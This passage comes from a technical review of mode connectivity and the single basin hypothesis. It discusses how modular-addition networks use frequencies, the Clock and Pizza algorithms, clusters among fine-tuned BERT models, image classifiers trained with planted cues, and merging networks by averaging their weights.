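If the single basin hypothesis allowed relabelling, Nanda's argument would not refute it for networks with one frequency. We could relabel one network to match the other's frequency, and a permutation could then pair their units by phase. But training rarely produces such networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found them only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched.

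When a network uses several frequencies, the same multiplier applies to all of them. For example, multiplying by 19 turns the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 into 40, 13, 12, 7 and 29. Since u and −u have the same effect on frequencies, the 112 multipliers give only 56 different relabellings, which can turn a set of five frequencies into at most 56 sets. The counts below come from a direct calculation, not a published source.

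| Frequencies used | Possible sets | Classes under relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,540 | 28 |
| 3 | 27,720 | 495 |
| 5 | 3,819,816 | 68,211 |
| 56 | 1 | 1 |

Every class of five-frequency sets contains exactly 56 sets, because no relabelling can move the frequencies in a set and leave the set as a whole unchanged. Such a relabelling would have to move the frequencies in cycles of equal length, and no length greater than 1 divides both 5 and 56. If two networks each have five frequencies chosen at random, the chance that relabelling can match their sets is therefore 1 in 68,211. Networks whose sets can be matched may still differ in how strongly they use each frequency.

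The classes also differ in how far the right answer outscores the best wrong one. This lead is 2.41 for the five key frequencies at equal strength, but only 0.085 for frequencies 1 to 5, because the right answer's immediate neighbours score almost as high. The waves would have to be about 28 times as high to produce the same lead. Relabelling never changes the lead, because it only changes which wrong answer gets which score.

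### Comparing a network with its own relabelled copy

We can also use a task's symmetries to examine the single basin hypothesis with one network at a time. Bökman and Kahl (2023) developed this idea in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* for image classifiers, with mirroring as the symmetry.

Suppose we train an image classifier, which slides small grids of weights called filters across each picture. We then train a second classifier from the same initial weights, on the same pictures in the same order, but with every initial filter and every picture flipped left to right. The second classifier remains a mirrored copy of the first at every step. If mirrored pictures are as common as the originals, the second training run is as likely as the first.

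The conjecture of Entezari and colleagues should therefore apply to the classifier and its mirrored copy, so that some permutation aligns the two. If the aligned weights are nearly equal, every filter must either be symmetric or have its mirror image in the same layer. Such a network is nearly equivariant, meaning that flipping the picture only flips and reorders the network's activations.

Bökman and Kahl tested this by aligning each trained network with its own mirrored copy and averaging the two. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy fell by 4.4 or 2.9 percentage points, depending on the training recipe. Jordan and colleagues had reported a fall of 20 points for two separately trained ResNet-50 networks. When Bökman and Kahl also trained a network to give the same output for a picture and its mirror image, accuracy barely fell. It fell more, by 6 to 12 points, for networks that other researchers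 had trained without labels, even though that training included mirrored pictures.

The same reasoning applies to modular addition, with relabelling in place of the mirror. The initial weights are random, so reordering the columns gives an equally likely starting point. SGD and AdamW apply the same rule to every weight, so the relabelled copy stays a copy throughout training if it trains on the relabelled questions. A random split is just as likely to contain those questions as the original ones.

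Suppose that, for every relabelling, some permutation brought a network close to its relabelled copy. Permutations don't change the strength of a frequency, so each frequency would need nearly the same strength in the network and in all its copies. For any two frequencies, some relabelling takes one to the other, so all 56 frequencies would have to be about equally strong.

The frequencies of a network with five key frequencies are not closed under relabelling. The copy made by multiplying by 19 has no frequency in common with the original. At least 35 of the network's 55 relabelled copies have none in common with it, because a copy can share a frequency with the original only if the multiplier is a ratio between two different key frequencies, and there are only 20 such ratios.

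A network that uses all 56 frequencies equally could be equivariant, because its waves add up to a score of 56 for the right answer and the same score, −0.5, for each of the 112 wrong ones. The wide, plain networks that He and colleagues trained come close to this.

Inferring nearly equal weights from a low barrier is heuristic, since the networks that Ito and colleagues aligned had low barriers but remained far apart. Bökman and Kahl also assume that applying the aligning permutation twice restores the original order, which may fail if several filters are almost identical. The argument from frequency strengths doesn't need this assumption, but it still relies on a low barrier implying nearly equal weights. It shows that a sparse network stays far from most of its relabelled copies, but not whether a barrier separates them.

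That would be easy to check without a second training run. Relabeling one grokked network gives a second solution with known, different frequencies and exactly the same loss on the full table.

### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks with the same frequencies can still use them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a second way to add numbers on a circle. It called this method the Pizza algorithm and the one Nanda and colleagues had found the Clock.

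The Clock multiplies waves to add the two angles. The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint of the points at angles wa and wb is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the network has to work out which line it is. ReLU units can do this using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which doubles the angle from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b). The score for each answer c is then

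|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor makes the network less confident when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

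Zhong and colleagues tested two one-layer transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every position equal attention.

| Measurement | Equal attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the gradients for the two inputs | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The first measurement compares how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses match if the network adds the embeddings before doing anything else, as the Pizza algorithm does. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's logit varies when a − b is fixed. A low value means the logit depends mainly on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the network with equal attention, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of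 the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention part-way between equal and ordinary. The learned algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became more ordinary, and wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary before they learned Clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and at most 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out their algorithms in detail.

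A Clock network and a Pizza network with the same frequencies give different logits, so no permutation of hidden units can turn one into the other. Relabelling can't either, because it neither adds nor removes the factor that depends on a − b. However, the single basin hypothesis compares networks trained in the same way, and the clearest examples of the two algorithms had different attention. A Clock and a Pizza trained with identical settings would be a stronger counterexample. Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in initialisation can change the algorithm, so such pairs may exist near the transition between the two algorithms.

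### One algorithm or several

The dispute over algorithms extends to other tasks of the same kind. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where every combination can be undone. Another group consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. (These reorderings are the network's training data and have nothing to do with the order of its hidden units.)

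Two teams trained the same kind of network on this group and reached different conclusions about the algorithm it learned. According to *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the earlier team, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), concluded that the network stores each reordering x as a matrix ρ(x), multiplies the matrices for a and b, and scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c. The right answer gets the highest score. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations of the plane, and the trace is then 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score.

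When Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment, they instead found hidden units that sorted the reorderings into cosets, the equal-sized bins into which a subgroup divides the full group. In the simplest case there are two bins, one for reorderings that take an even number of swaps and one for those that take an odd number. Other units indicated whether a particular object ended up in a particular position, and 25 such facts are more than enough to identify any reordering of five objects.

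The evidence comes from 128 networks trained on reorderings of five objects and 100 trained on reorderings of six. Over 99.2% of the hidden units met the criterion for sorting by cosets, and most of those had almost constant input within each bin. Deleting the units that failed the criterion left the accuracy of 126 of the 128 networks unchanged.

Stander and colleagues also changed the networks to test their account, in which a unit detects a coset when its inputs from the two reorderings cancel. As this predicts, accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed the sign of both inputs. It fell to 0% when they reversed only one. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which should make the cancellation easier to detect, lowered the loss. They argue that the matrix account predicts neither this improvement nor the sorting by cosets, and that most of the evidence for matrices also fits cosets. They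 found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simple case of even and odd reorderings.

This disagreement is about which algorithm a network uses, not how many solutions training finds. But it makes the algorithm a poor basis for counting solutions, because two teams identified different algorithms in the same kind of network.

McCracken and colleagues propose that one abstract algorithm covers all these cases. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a given remainder form a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

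A prime such as 113 has no divisors except 1 and itself, so addition modulo 113 has no useful exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues instead define an approximate coset as a run of adjacent numbers on the clock of a given frequency. They prove that a ReLU unit with single-frequency weights is active only on such runs. Units that share a frequency narrow the answer to a neighbourhood on their clock, and combining several clocks leaves one answer. Exact cosets are a special case, so the proposal also covers the results of Stander and colleagues.

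In one test, researchers replaced the first-layer units of trained networks with fitted waves of a single frequency. Accuracy usually stayed at 100% in plain networks and transformers with one to four layers, though later layers of the transformers needed additional terms. When the modulus was 66, which has several divisors, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

They also prove that a network needs only a few frequencies. If m frequencies are random and equally strong, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

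m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, six random frequencies have at least an even chance of a lead above 1.2 (taking ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2). The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n. The exception was plain networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which used all the available frequencies. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. This change matters for the single basin hypothesis, because it separates the networks that could be equivariant to relabelling from the sparse ones that can't.

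The case for a common algorithm relies on remapping, which relabels the numbers separately for each unit so that the unit's frequency becomes 1. After remapping, units from a plain network, a Clock and a Pizza look alike. But relabelling a whole network uses one multiplier for all its units. For p = 113, multiplying by 8 turns frequency 14 into 1 and frequency 35 into 54, and no single multiplier turns both into 1. Two networks can therefore share the abstract algorithm and still belong to different classes among the 68,211.

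McCracken and colleagues accept that the details differ between networks. They compare their template to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph, which two programs can implement with quite different machine code. In this comparison, the weights correspond to the machine code. Loss barriers depend on the weights, so a shared template is no evidence that two networks lie in one basin.

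### How similar are two training runs?

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured the similarity using plain networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and p = 31. When only the random starting weights differed, the logits of two trained networks had a correlation of 0.446, where 1 means the same pattern of scores. When the learning rule also differed, the correlation was between 0.427 and 0.467. A new random seed alone thus changed the outputs about as much as a new seed and a new learning rule together.

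A rough calculation suggests that partly overlapping frequencies could produce such a value. If logits were sums of equally strong waves, the correlation between two networks' logits would equal the share of frequencies they have in common. If each network had a random 7 of the 15 available frequencies, they would share 7/15 of their frequencies on average, giving a correlation of about 0.47. Sager and colleagues found that about seven frequencies were enough to recover 95% of a network's accuracy. However, the Fourier formula explained only 57% of the variance in its logits, so the close agreement may be a coincidence.

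They still conclude that all the learning rules that led to grokking produced the same algorithm. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every case, which rules out the Pizza algorithm. In the networks where they checked, the fitted Fourier formula alone was also correct on every held-out question.

The learning rule did determine how many units contributed. With the Adam optimiser, some units received much smaller gradients than others, and weight decay shrank their weights until they hardly contributed. The effective number of units in the first hidden layer was about 154 out of 256. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every unit, the effective number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

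The rescaled networks also relied on more frequencies. With only the six strongest input frequencies left, their accuracy was 69%, compared with 86% for the ordinary networks. Their hidden activations were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.74 between rescaled networks and 0.57 between ordinary ones, on a measure that ignores the order of the units. We would expect this from the relabelling argument, since networks that use the frequencies more evenly have less room to differ. But the experiment was small, and it also changed the number of active units.

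The starting weights can have a similar effect on how a network stores its solution. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with p = 113 and scaled down the initial weights until the networks learned steadily instead of grokking. In both cases, most hidden units specialised in a single frequency, but some of the networks that learned steadily were far easier to compress. With stronger weight decay, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by 5%, although the single-frequency pattern was breaking down in those networks.

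Training can also move a network from a concentrated solution to a more spread-out one. Sager and colleagues took a network that had grokked with Adam and began equalising its gradients. Within 300 epochs, its effective number of units rose from 60% of the layer to over 95%, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. The two solutions therefore appear to be joined by a path of accurate networks, which fits the view that solutions form one connected region. Sager and colleagues did not measure the loss on the straight line between the two solutions or report whether the key frequencies changed along the path.

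## Do distinct solutions also appear on language and image tasks?

Modular addition is an unusual task because its data contain no noise, relabelling turns its solutions into one another exactly, and a network needs only a few of many equally good frequencies. If separate solutions appear only under these conditions, modular addition is an isolated exception to the single basin hypothesis. But in 2022, one team reported separate solutions in text classifiers and another reported them in image classifiers.

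### Text classifiers in two clusters

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied copies of BERT, a language model, after further training (fine-tuning) on three tasks:

- MNLI: decide whether one sentence follows from another (100 networks).
- QQP: decide whether two questions mean the same thing (100 networks).
- CoLA: decide whether an English sentence is acceptable (48 networks).

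Every network started from the same pretrained BERT weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the small output layer for MNLI and QQP.

Each task has a second test that exposes shortcuts. On MNLI, for example, a network can do well by answering "yes" whenever the second sentence repeats words from the first. This shortcut fails for "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". HANS, the second test for MNLI, consists of sentence pairs built around such shortcuts. The second test for QQP uses questions with rearranged words, and the one for CoLA uses sentences from different linguistics papers.

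The team grouped the networks by "convexity gap", the largest barrier on any part of the straight line between two networks. Grouping them by the ordinary barrier, which is measured over the whole line, gave weaker clusters. Suppose the loss along a line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.5. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.15, the height of the bump between the two dips.

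The table gives the average scores of the two clusters on each task. The F1 score and the Matthews correlation both equal 1 for perfect answers.

| Task and measure | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | Ordinary | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, accuracy | HANS, word overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 | Ordinary | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, F1 | Rearranged words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
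| CoLA, Matthews correlation | Ordinary | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | Other papers | 0.537 | 0.576 |

MNLI gives the clearest result. The two clusters of networks differ by half a point on the ordinary test, but the larger one scores three times as high on the word-overlap part of HANS. However, networks that did well on another part of HANS, about grammatical phrases, tended to be in the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues conclude that networks in the larger cluster use sentence structure, including some misleading shortcuts based on it, while those in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words.

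The evidence from the other two tasks is less convincing. On QQP, performance on the ordinary test predicts the convexity gaps better than performance on the rearranged questions does, so the clusters may partly reflect how well the networks learned the task. On CoLA, the smaller cluster contains only one network.

### What the clusters imply for a single basin

These barriers are surprising because a shared starting point usually makes linear connectivity more likely. Yao and colleagues write that linear connectivity usually occurs when networks share early training or have been aligned by symmetries. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) likewise argues that fine-tuned networks share a long training history, which makes averaging them more plausible than averaging independently trained ones.

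Reordering units doesn't seem to help either. When Juneja and colleagues used the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to align the units within each attention head, the best match they found left every unit where it was. They acknowledge that another permutation might work.

The MNLI result is still compatible with the hypothesis read literally, because the hypothesis is only about *most* solutions. The smaller cluster contains 12 of the 100 networks, and Entezari and colleagues allowed a small share of solutions to lie outside the main set. In about 79% of all pairs, both networks come from the same cluster. The networks are also all variations on one pretrained BERT, so they provide little evidence about solutions reached from independent random starts.

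The clusters are consistent with claim (a), that all solutions lie in one path-connected region. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the MNLI clusters. The ordinary loss stayed nearly constant along these paths, though performance on word overlap was poor. They also measured the loss across triangles with three networks at the corners. Even when all three networks came from the same cluster, the loss rose somewhat in the middle, so the clusters were not fully convex.

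Two further experiments suggest that the clusters depend on how the models are trained. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, and they did better on word overlap. With BERT, training the output layer first and then the whole network greatly reduced the convexity gaps and removed the strong clustering.

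### Later evidence from language

Differences between training runs persist in more recent work. In *UNMASK* (2026), three ordinary fine-tuning runs of BERT averaged 9.5% on word overlap, with a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points. The spread is wide, but three runs are too few to reveal clusters, and test scores alone don't show whether barriers separate the networks.

Juneja and colleagues also tracked their QQP networks through three epochs of fine-tuning. Some near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. The researchers concluded that basins trap training runs. However, *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI for more than 10 epochs, instead of the usual three, significantly improves HANS scores. Those networks may have moved to another basin or improved within their own,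 so the result doesn't refute the researchers' conclusion, but it is a reason to repeat their experiment with longer training.

Small language models that learn to turn statements into questions are a closer parallel to modular addition. "My dog can swim" becomes "Can my dog swim?" whether the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. In "My dog that has barked can swim", the first auxiliary is "has", so only the second rule correctly moves "can". *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) used training data on which both rules are always right, so a network following either one scores 100% on ordinary test questions. On sentences where the rules differ, the main-clause rule scores 100% and the first-auxiliary rule scores 0%.

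*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained such models from scratch with 80 random seeds. For some mixtures of training data, the networks split into two groups, one near 0% and the other near 100%. When 90% of the data favoured the correct rule, six-layer networks formed two groups, but three-layer networks formed a single group around 70%. Different solutions can therefore appear without shared pretrained weights or an exact symmetry between the solutions. Testing the single basin hypothesis would still require measuring the loss between networks from the two groups after aligning them.

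*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) measured performance along straight lines between an adapter (a small set of added weights) trained in English and one trained in another language. There was no error barrier for sentence inference or question answering, where the English adapter also worked in the other language. Connectivity broke down for mathematics. This fits the link between connectivity and generalisation that Juneja and colleagues proposed. However, the adapters learned from different data, so the result doesn't show that one training set leads to several solutions.

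### Images with planted cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) asked whether barriers separate image classifiers that rely on different parts of a picture. They described each picture by independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background. A network is invariant to a factor if changing it at random doesn't increase the loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same factors.

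Lubana and colleagues added easy cues to the pictures to control which factors a network used. In CIFAR-10, they added a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position indicated the class. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour and position together encoded the class number. For a third dataset, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing that matched its class. They tested the networks with the cue present, absent or randomised, and with the cue intact but the original picture replaced.

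They then compared networks trained with cues to networks trained without them, using VGG-13 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell along the straight line between the two kinds of network, even after activation matching. Curved paths with a single bend kept accuracy high on the data used to find them. But networks along these paths responded differently to the altered pictures, so the mechanism changed from one end of the path to the other.

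This is weaker evidence against a single basin than the modular addition results, where networks reach different solutions from the same data, because the two networks here learned from different data. The different cues may also not fully explain the barrier, since Ainsworth and colleagues found that barriers remained between standard-width ResNets trained on the same pictures, even after matching.

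Lubana and colleagues avoided the second problem by fine-tuning networks trained with cues on a set of pictures without cues. With a small or medium learning rate, the network usually stayed linearly connected to its starting point and still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the cue. But a large learning rate also moves the weights further, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new mechanism from the effect of distance.

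They also tried to create a barrier deliberately, using connectivity-based fine-tuning, which adds two terms to the loss. One raises the loss on the line back to the original network, and the other makes the network's internal responses to pictures with and without cues more alike. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks originally trained with cues in 60% of the pictures, then fine-tuned on 2,500 pictures without cues.

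| Fine-tuning method | No cue | Cue present | Cue randomised | Picture replaced, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
| Connectivity-based, without the barrier term | 75.8% | 93% | 69.3% | 24.4% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still predicted the class indicated by the cue for 83.4% of pictures that belonged to another class. Connectivity-based fine-tuning reduced this to about chance. Without the barrier term, the network still relied partly on the cue. Forcing a barrier therefore helped change the mechanism, although the other term also accounted for much of the change.

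### What is proved and what is conjectured

Lubana and colleagues state as a proposition that low-loss paths connect mechanistically different solutions if the network has enough spare units. Their proof relies on two earlier results. One assumes that all solutions in the smallest network that can solve the task are permuted copies of one another, which rules out different mechanisms in that network. The other, a 2019 theorem by Nguyen, doesn't need this assumption but requires a layer with two hidden units per training example. For the full addition table with p = 113, that would be 25,538 units, compared with 512 in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed.

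Their best-known claim is the conjecture that two solutions must be mechanistically different if they cannot be linearly connected after accounting for the architecture's symmetries. The experiments support it, but the theorem offered in its favour is about the converse. It shows that in a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, solutions relying on features of different complexity cannot be linearly connected under any permutation.

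Even that theorem needs a further condition. Suppose network A uses only the first half of its hidden units and network B only the second half, with the weights into the unused units set to zero. Because the output weights are fixed and the units are ReLUs, the network at a fraction λ of the way from A to B outputs (1 − λ) times A's output plus λ times B's. If A and B both give the correct output for every example, so does every network between them, whatever features they use. Training may never produce such a pair, but the theorem still has to exclude it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, also warns that the absence of a barrier between two networks doesn't guarantee that they use the same mechanism.

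The conjecture must also allow for symmetries other than permutation. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves that rescaling can create arbitrarily high barriers that may remain even after permuting units in the first two layers. Lubana and colleagues, like Entezari and colleagues, set rescaling aside because of how SGD behaves.

Modular addition could provide a counterexample to the conjecture. The factors behind each question are the numbers a and b. If we change either number at random but keep the old answer, the loss rises for every network that can add. By the definition above, all such networks are mechanistically similar, whatever their frequencies. If a barrier between two of them remained after accounting for every symmetry of the architecture, the conjecture would be false. A finer definition could treat each frequency as a separate factor, but changing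 a number's position on one clock means changing the number itself, which also changes its position on every other clock.

### Choosing a few features or learning them all

Image networks may align because they all learn nearly the same complete set of features. Two networks would then differ mainly in which unit detects which feature, and permuting the units could correct that. The near-equivariance that Bökman and Kahl found fits this explanation, since it requires a network to learn many filters along with their mirror images.

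Lubana and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect complete sets. They argue that a network will learn every useful feature of the same complexity, because gradient descent tends to increase the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. Modular addition tests this argument well because relabelling can turn any frequency into any other, which makes all 56 equally complex. Plain networks with one hidden layer use nearly all the frequencies, as the argument predicts. But the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five, so equal complexity is not enough to make a network learn every useful feature.

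Image networks could also align because they learn the same subset of the available features. Lubana and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden units on data with two features, each sufficient to predict the label. One feature needed only a single straight boundary to separate the classes, while the other needed several boundaries. Networks trained with both features relied only on the simple one. After permutation, straight lines connected two networks that used the same feature but not two that used different ones. If most image datasets have a simplest set of useful features, networks trained from different seeds may learn that set and leave out the rest. In modular addition, no frequency is simpler than the others, so chance determines which ones a network learns.

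The text classifiers fit this account because relying on word overlap and relying on sentence structure score almost equally well on the ordinary test, so different runs can learn different strategies. MNLI is noisy and has no exact symmetry between the two strategies, so distinct clusters require neither noise-free data nor an exact symmetry. Juneja and colleagues suggest another reason why text differs from images. Image classifiers may mostly combine local textures and curves, whereas grammar applies to a whole sentence.

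Successful averaging doesn't prove that two networks have the same features. Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks can be averaged without permuting their units because the networks rely on different units. Evidence for complete sets of features has to come from measuring the features directly.

### Experiments that would distinguish the explanations

In modular addition, McCracken and colleagues switched plain networks with one hidden layer from using all frequencies to using a handful by adding a trainable embedding. Researchers could train pairs with and without the embedding at the same width and measure the barriers after matching. If complete feature sets explain alignment, the barriers should be lower for the networks that use every frequency.

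Varying weight decay and width would test the same idea, but both also affect barriers in other ways. A better experiment would fix the embedding to contain only chosen frequencies, then train the remaining weights from different random starts. This would provide pairs of networks with the same or different frequencies at every setting. If different frequencies cause the barrier, only the pairs with different frequencies should keep a high barrier after matching and rescaling. Researchers could also vary the number of available features by changing p.

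One could plant ten equally easy cues in every image and train networks on the same data from different seeds. Randomising one cue at a time would show which cues each network uses. If every network used all ten, this would support the argument about margins. If networks used different subsets, one could test whether pairs with fewer cues in common had higher barriers. Repeating this with more cues, narrower networks and stronger weight decay could show when networks begin to learn only some of the cues.

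For text, the obvious next step is to repeat the MNLI experiment with BERT models pretrained from different random initializations. Aligning them would probably require rotating their residual streams, as it did for the transformers in Theus et al. If the two clusters remained separate after alignment, they would be much stronger evidence against a single basin than clusters of models that all started from the same pretrained weights.

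## What follows for mode connectivity research and model merging

Two modular addition networks of Gromov's type with different frequencies can have a substantial loss barrier between them but no accuracy barrier. The single basin hypothesis is usually stated without specifying whether barriers should be measured in loss or accuracy.

### A version that an experiment could refute

A testable version of the single-basin claim has to specify which symmetries it allows (permutations alone, rotations as well, or also relabelling of the numbers), the training procedure, and the share of runs that may be exceptions. Otherwise a defender can dismiss any pair of networks that contradicts it as untypical.

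Claims should also specify a width, because any failure of a claim about "sufficiently wide" networks can be explained by saying the network was too narrow. Testing only one or two widths may also mislead. Zhan et al. (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, found that as a network widens, the barrier after permutation falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. For very wide networks, the barrier shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, where m is the width, so quadrupling the width halves this bound.

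A suitable version of the single-basin claim might cover transformers with 512 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 113 with AdamW and a weight decay of 1. It would state that for at least 95% of pairs, some permutation of one network's units keeps accuracy along the straight line between their weights within two percentage points of the accuracy at the endpoints. Nobody can try every permutation, so the claim should also specify the search algorithm to be falsifiable.

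### One permutation for a whole training run

The number of networks that one permutation must align also matters. The weak claim is that each pair of networks has its own permutation, and the strong claim is that each network has a single permutation that works with all the others. Sharma and colleagues place a "simultaneous" claim between these two, in which one permutation aligns two sequences of networks at each step.

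Sharma and colleagues tested pairs of VGG-16 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They found a permutation that matched the finished networks, then applied it to versions saved during training. The error barrier was between 3% and 8% at every stage, compared with around 70% for the finished networks without permutation. They call such networks "essentially" linearly connected, although even 3% is above the 2% cut-off that Frankle and colleagues used.

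Sharma and colleagues also tested the permutation on pruned networks, repeatedly removing the smallest 20% of the remaining weights and retraining. The permutation found for the full networks aligned the pruned ones better than a new search on the pruned networks did. They then used the permutation to transfer the pattern of surviving weights from one network to the other, and retrained the second network. It still reached its full accuracy after 12 rounds of pruning, with about 7% of its weights left. A low barrier alone would not guarantee this result, which suggests that the matched units have similar functions in the two networks.

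To test the strong claim, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, aligned A and B separately with C, and measured the barrier between the aligned A and B. The barrier fell as the networks grew wider but stayed much higher than when they aligned A and B directly. The direct and indirect permutations also had little in common, and extra width did not make them more alike. They conjecture that strong connectivity holds for very wide networks, which is consistent with their results but not established by them.

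### Why pairs are not enough

Two networks that each connect to a third don't always connect to each other. Whether they do seems to depend on the networks and the search. *Mode Combinability* (2023) reports that two networks aligned with a third were also linearly connected to each other. Its three-network example used ResNet-20s at 40 times the standard width, so it may not conflict with the results of Sharma and colleagues.

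*C²M³* (2024) instead tested alignment around a cycle of networks. If we align A with B, B with C and C with A, the combined permutation should bring A back to where it started. With the method of Ainsworth and colleagues, A ended up in a different basin. *C²M³* avoids this by searching for permutations that are consistent around every cycle.

Larger groups of networks are even harder to merge. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained groups of five ResNet-20 networks and averaged each group's weights in random proportions. The table shows how many percentage points the averaged network's accuracy fell below the average accuracy of the five.

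| Dataset | No permutation | Each network matched to the first | All five matched jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7 | 25.8 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.2 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53.8 | 46.3 | 44.5 |

Lion and colleagues' search may have missed permutations that work, so their conclusion that permutations can't bring an ordinary group of networks into one basin is too strong. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, also found that methods designed for two networks can fail for several, but their own method, which adjusts all the permutations together using a straight-through estimator, did better. The merged network had nearly the same test loss as the originals, and the barriers between all the permuted pairs were small.

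A single set of permutations that connects all the networks is better evidence for a shared basin than any number of separately connected pairs. However, the search used all the networks to choose the permutations. A harder test would be to keep those permutations fixed, train one more network, and check whether a single permutation connects it to all the others.

### Merging networks by averaging their weights

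Engineers average the weights of several trained networks to get a single network that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. Aligning the networks' units before averaging helps if each unit has a counterpart in the other network, but two modular addition networks with no frequencies in common have no such counterparts.

Merging many networks at once adds a further difficulty. The MergeMany algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues aligns each network in turn with the average of the others, but before alignment that average may perform poorly and lie outside any basin. In *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) tested the algorithm on 1,600 plain networks trained on CIFAR-10, merging them in 400 groups of four and then 200 groups of eight. Accuracy was much lower for the groups of eight than for the groups of four.

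Franke and colleagues' alternative merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, so eight networks take seven merges. The merged networks were more accurate than MergeMany's but less accurate than the originals, and going from four to eight networks only made the results slightly more variable. Even with two networks, Franke and colleagues could not reproduce the zero barrier that Ainsworth and colleagues had reported, though they used another programmer's version of the code. The pairwise scheme also does not show that the eight original networks share a basin, because its later stages align averaged networks rather than trained ones.

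The merged networks withstood strong adversarial attacks (small changes to a picture designed to cause mistakes) better than the originals. Their weights also became smaller at each stage, which Franke and colleagues interpret as a form of regularisation. Geometry explains part of this shrinkage, because if two weight vectors have length r and lie a distance d apart, their average has length √(r² − d²/4). The shrinkage therefore suggests that the networks remained well apart after alignment.

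### Merging without matching

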